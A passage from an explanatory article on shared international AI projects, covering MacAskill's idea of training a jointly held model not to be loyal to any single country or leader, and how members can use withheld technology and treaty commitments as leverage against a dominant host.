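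MacAskill also wants the members to train the model not to be loyal to any single country or person, and to treat changing that as a major decision. This could stop a leader from immediately using the model to carry out illegal orders. A host that held the weights could retrain the model, but that would take time and skilled staff, some of whom might refuse or tell others.

The right to leave a partnership gives a member more leverage if it can withhold something the others need. Britain could withhold its order for jets in 2006 because it hadn't yet placed it. Its government seems to want similar leverage in AI. In the June debate, a minister said the country wanted to supply technologies "that no one else can do without", and mentioned a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The Netherlands already has such a technology in ASML's machines. Withholding them would hurt the United States over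 a few years, but if AI improved as suddenly as MacAskill fears, the contest could be over in months, before that harm built up.

Most hosts aren't that determined most of the time. Washington ended the June controls in less than three weeks and, by British accounts, gave way on the testers after a few weeks of talks. No treaty forced it to do either, but it had customers and allies to lose. Votes and promises are worth having against a host like this, because an administrative order that it could otherwise issue quietly becomes an open breach that someone has to defend. But no country should rely on them for its hospitals or its army. A member would be safer insisting on working servers at home before it pays most of its contribution.
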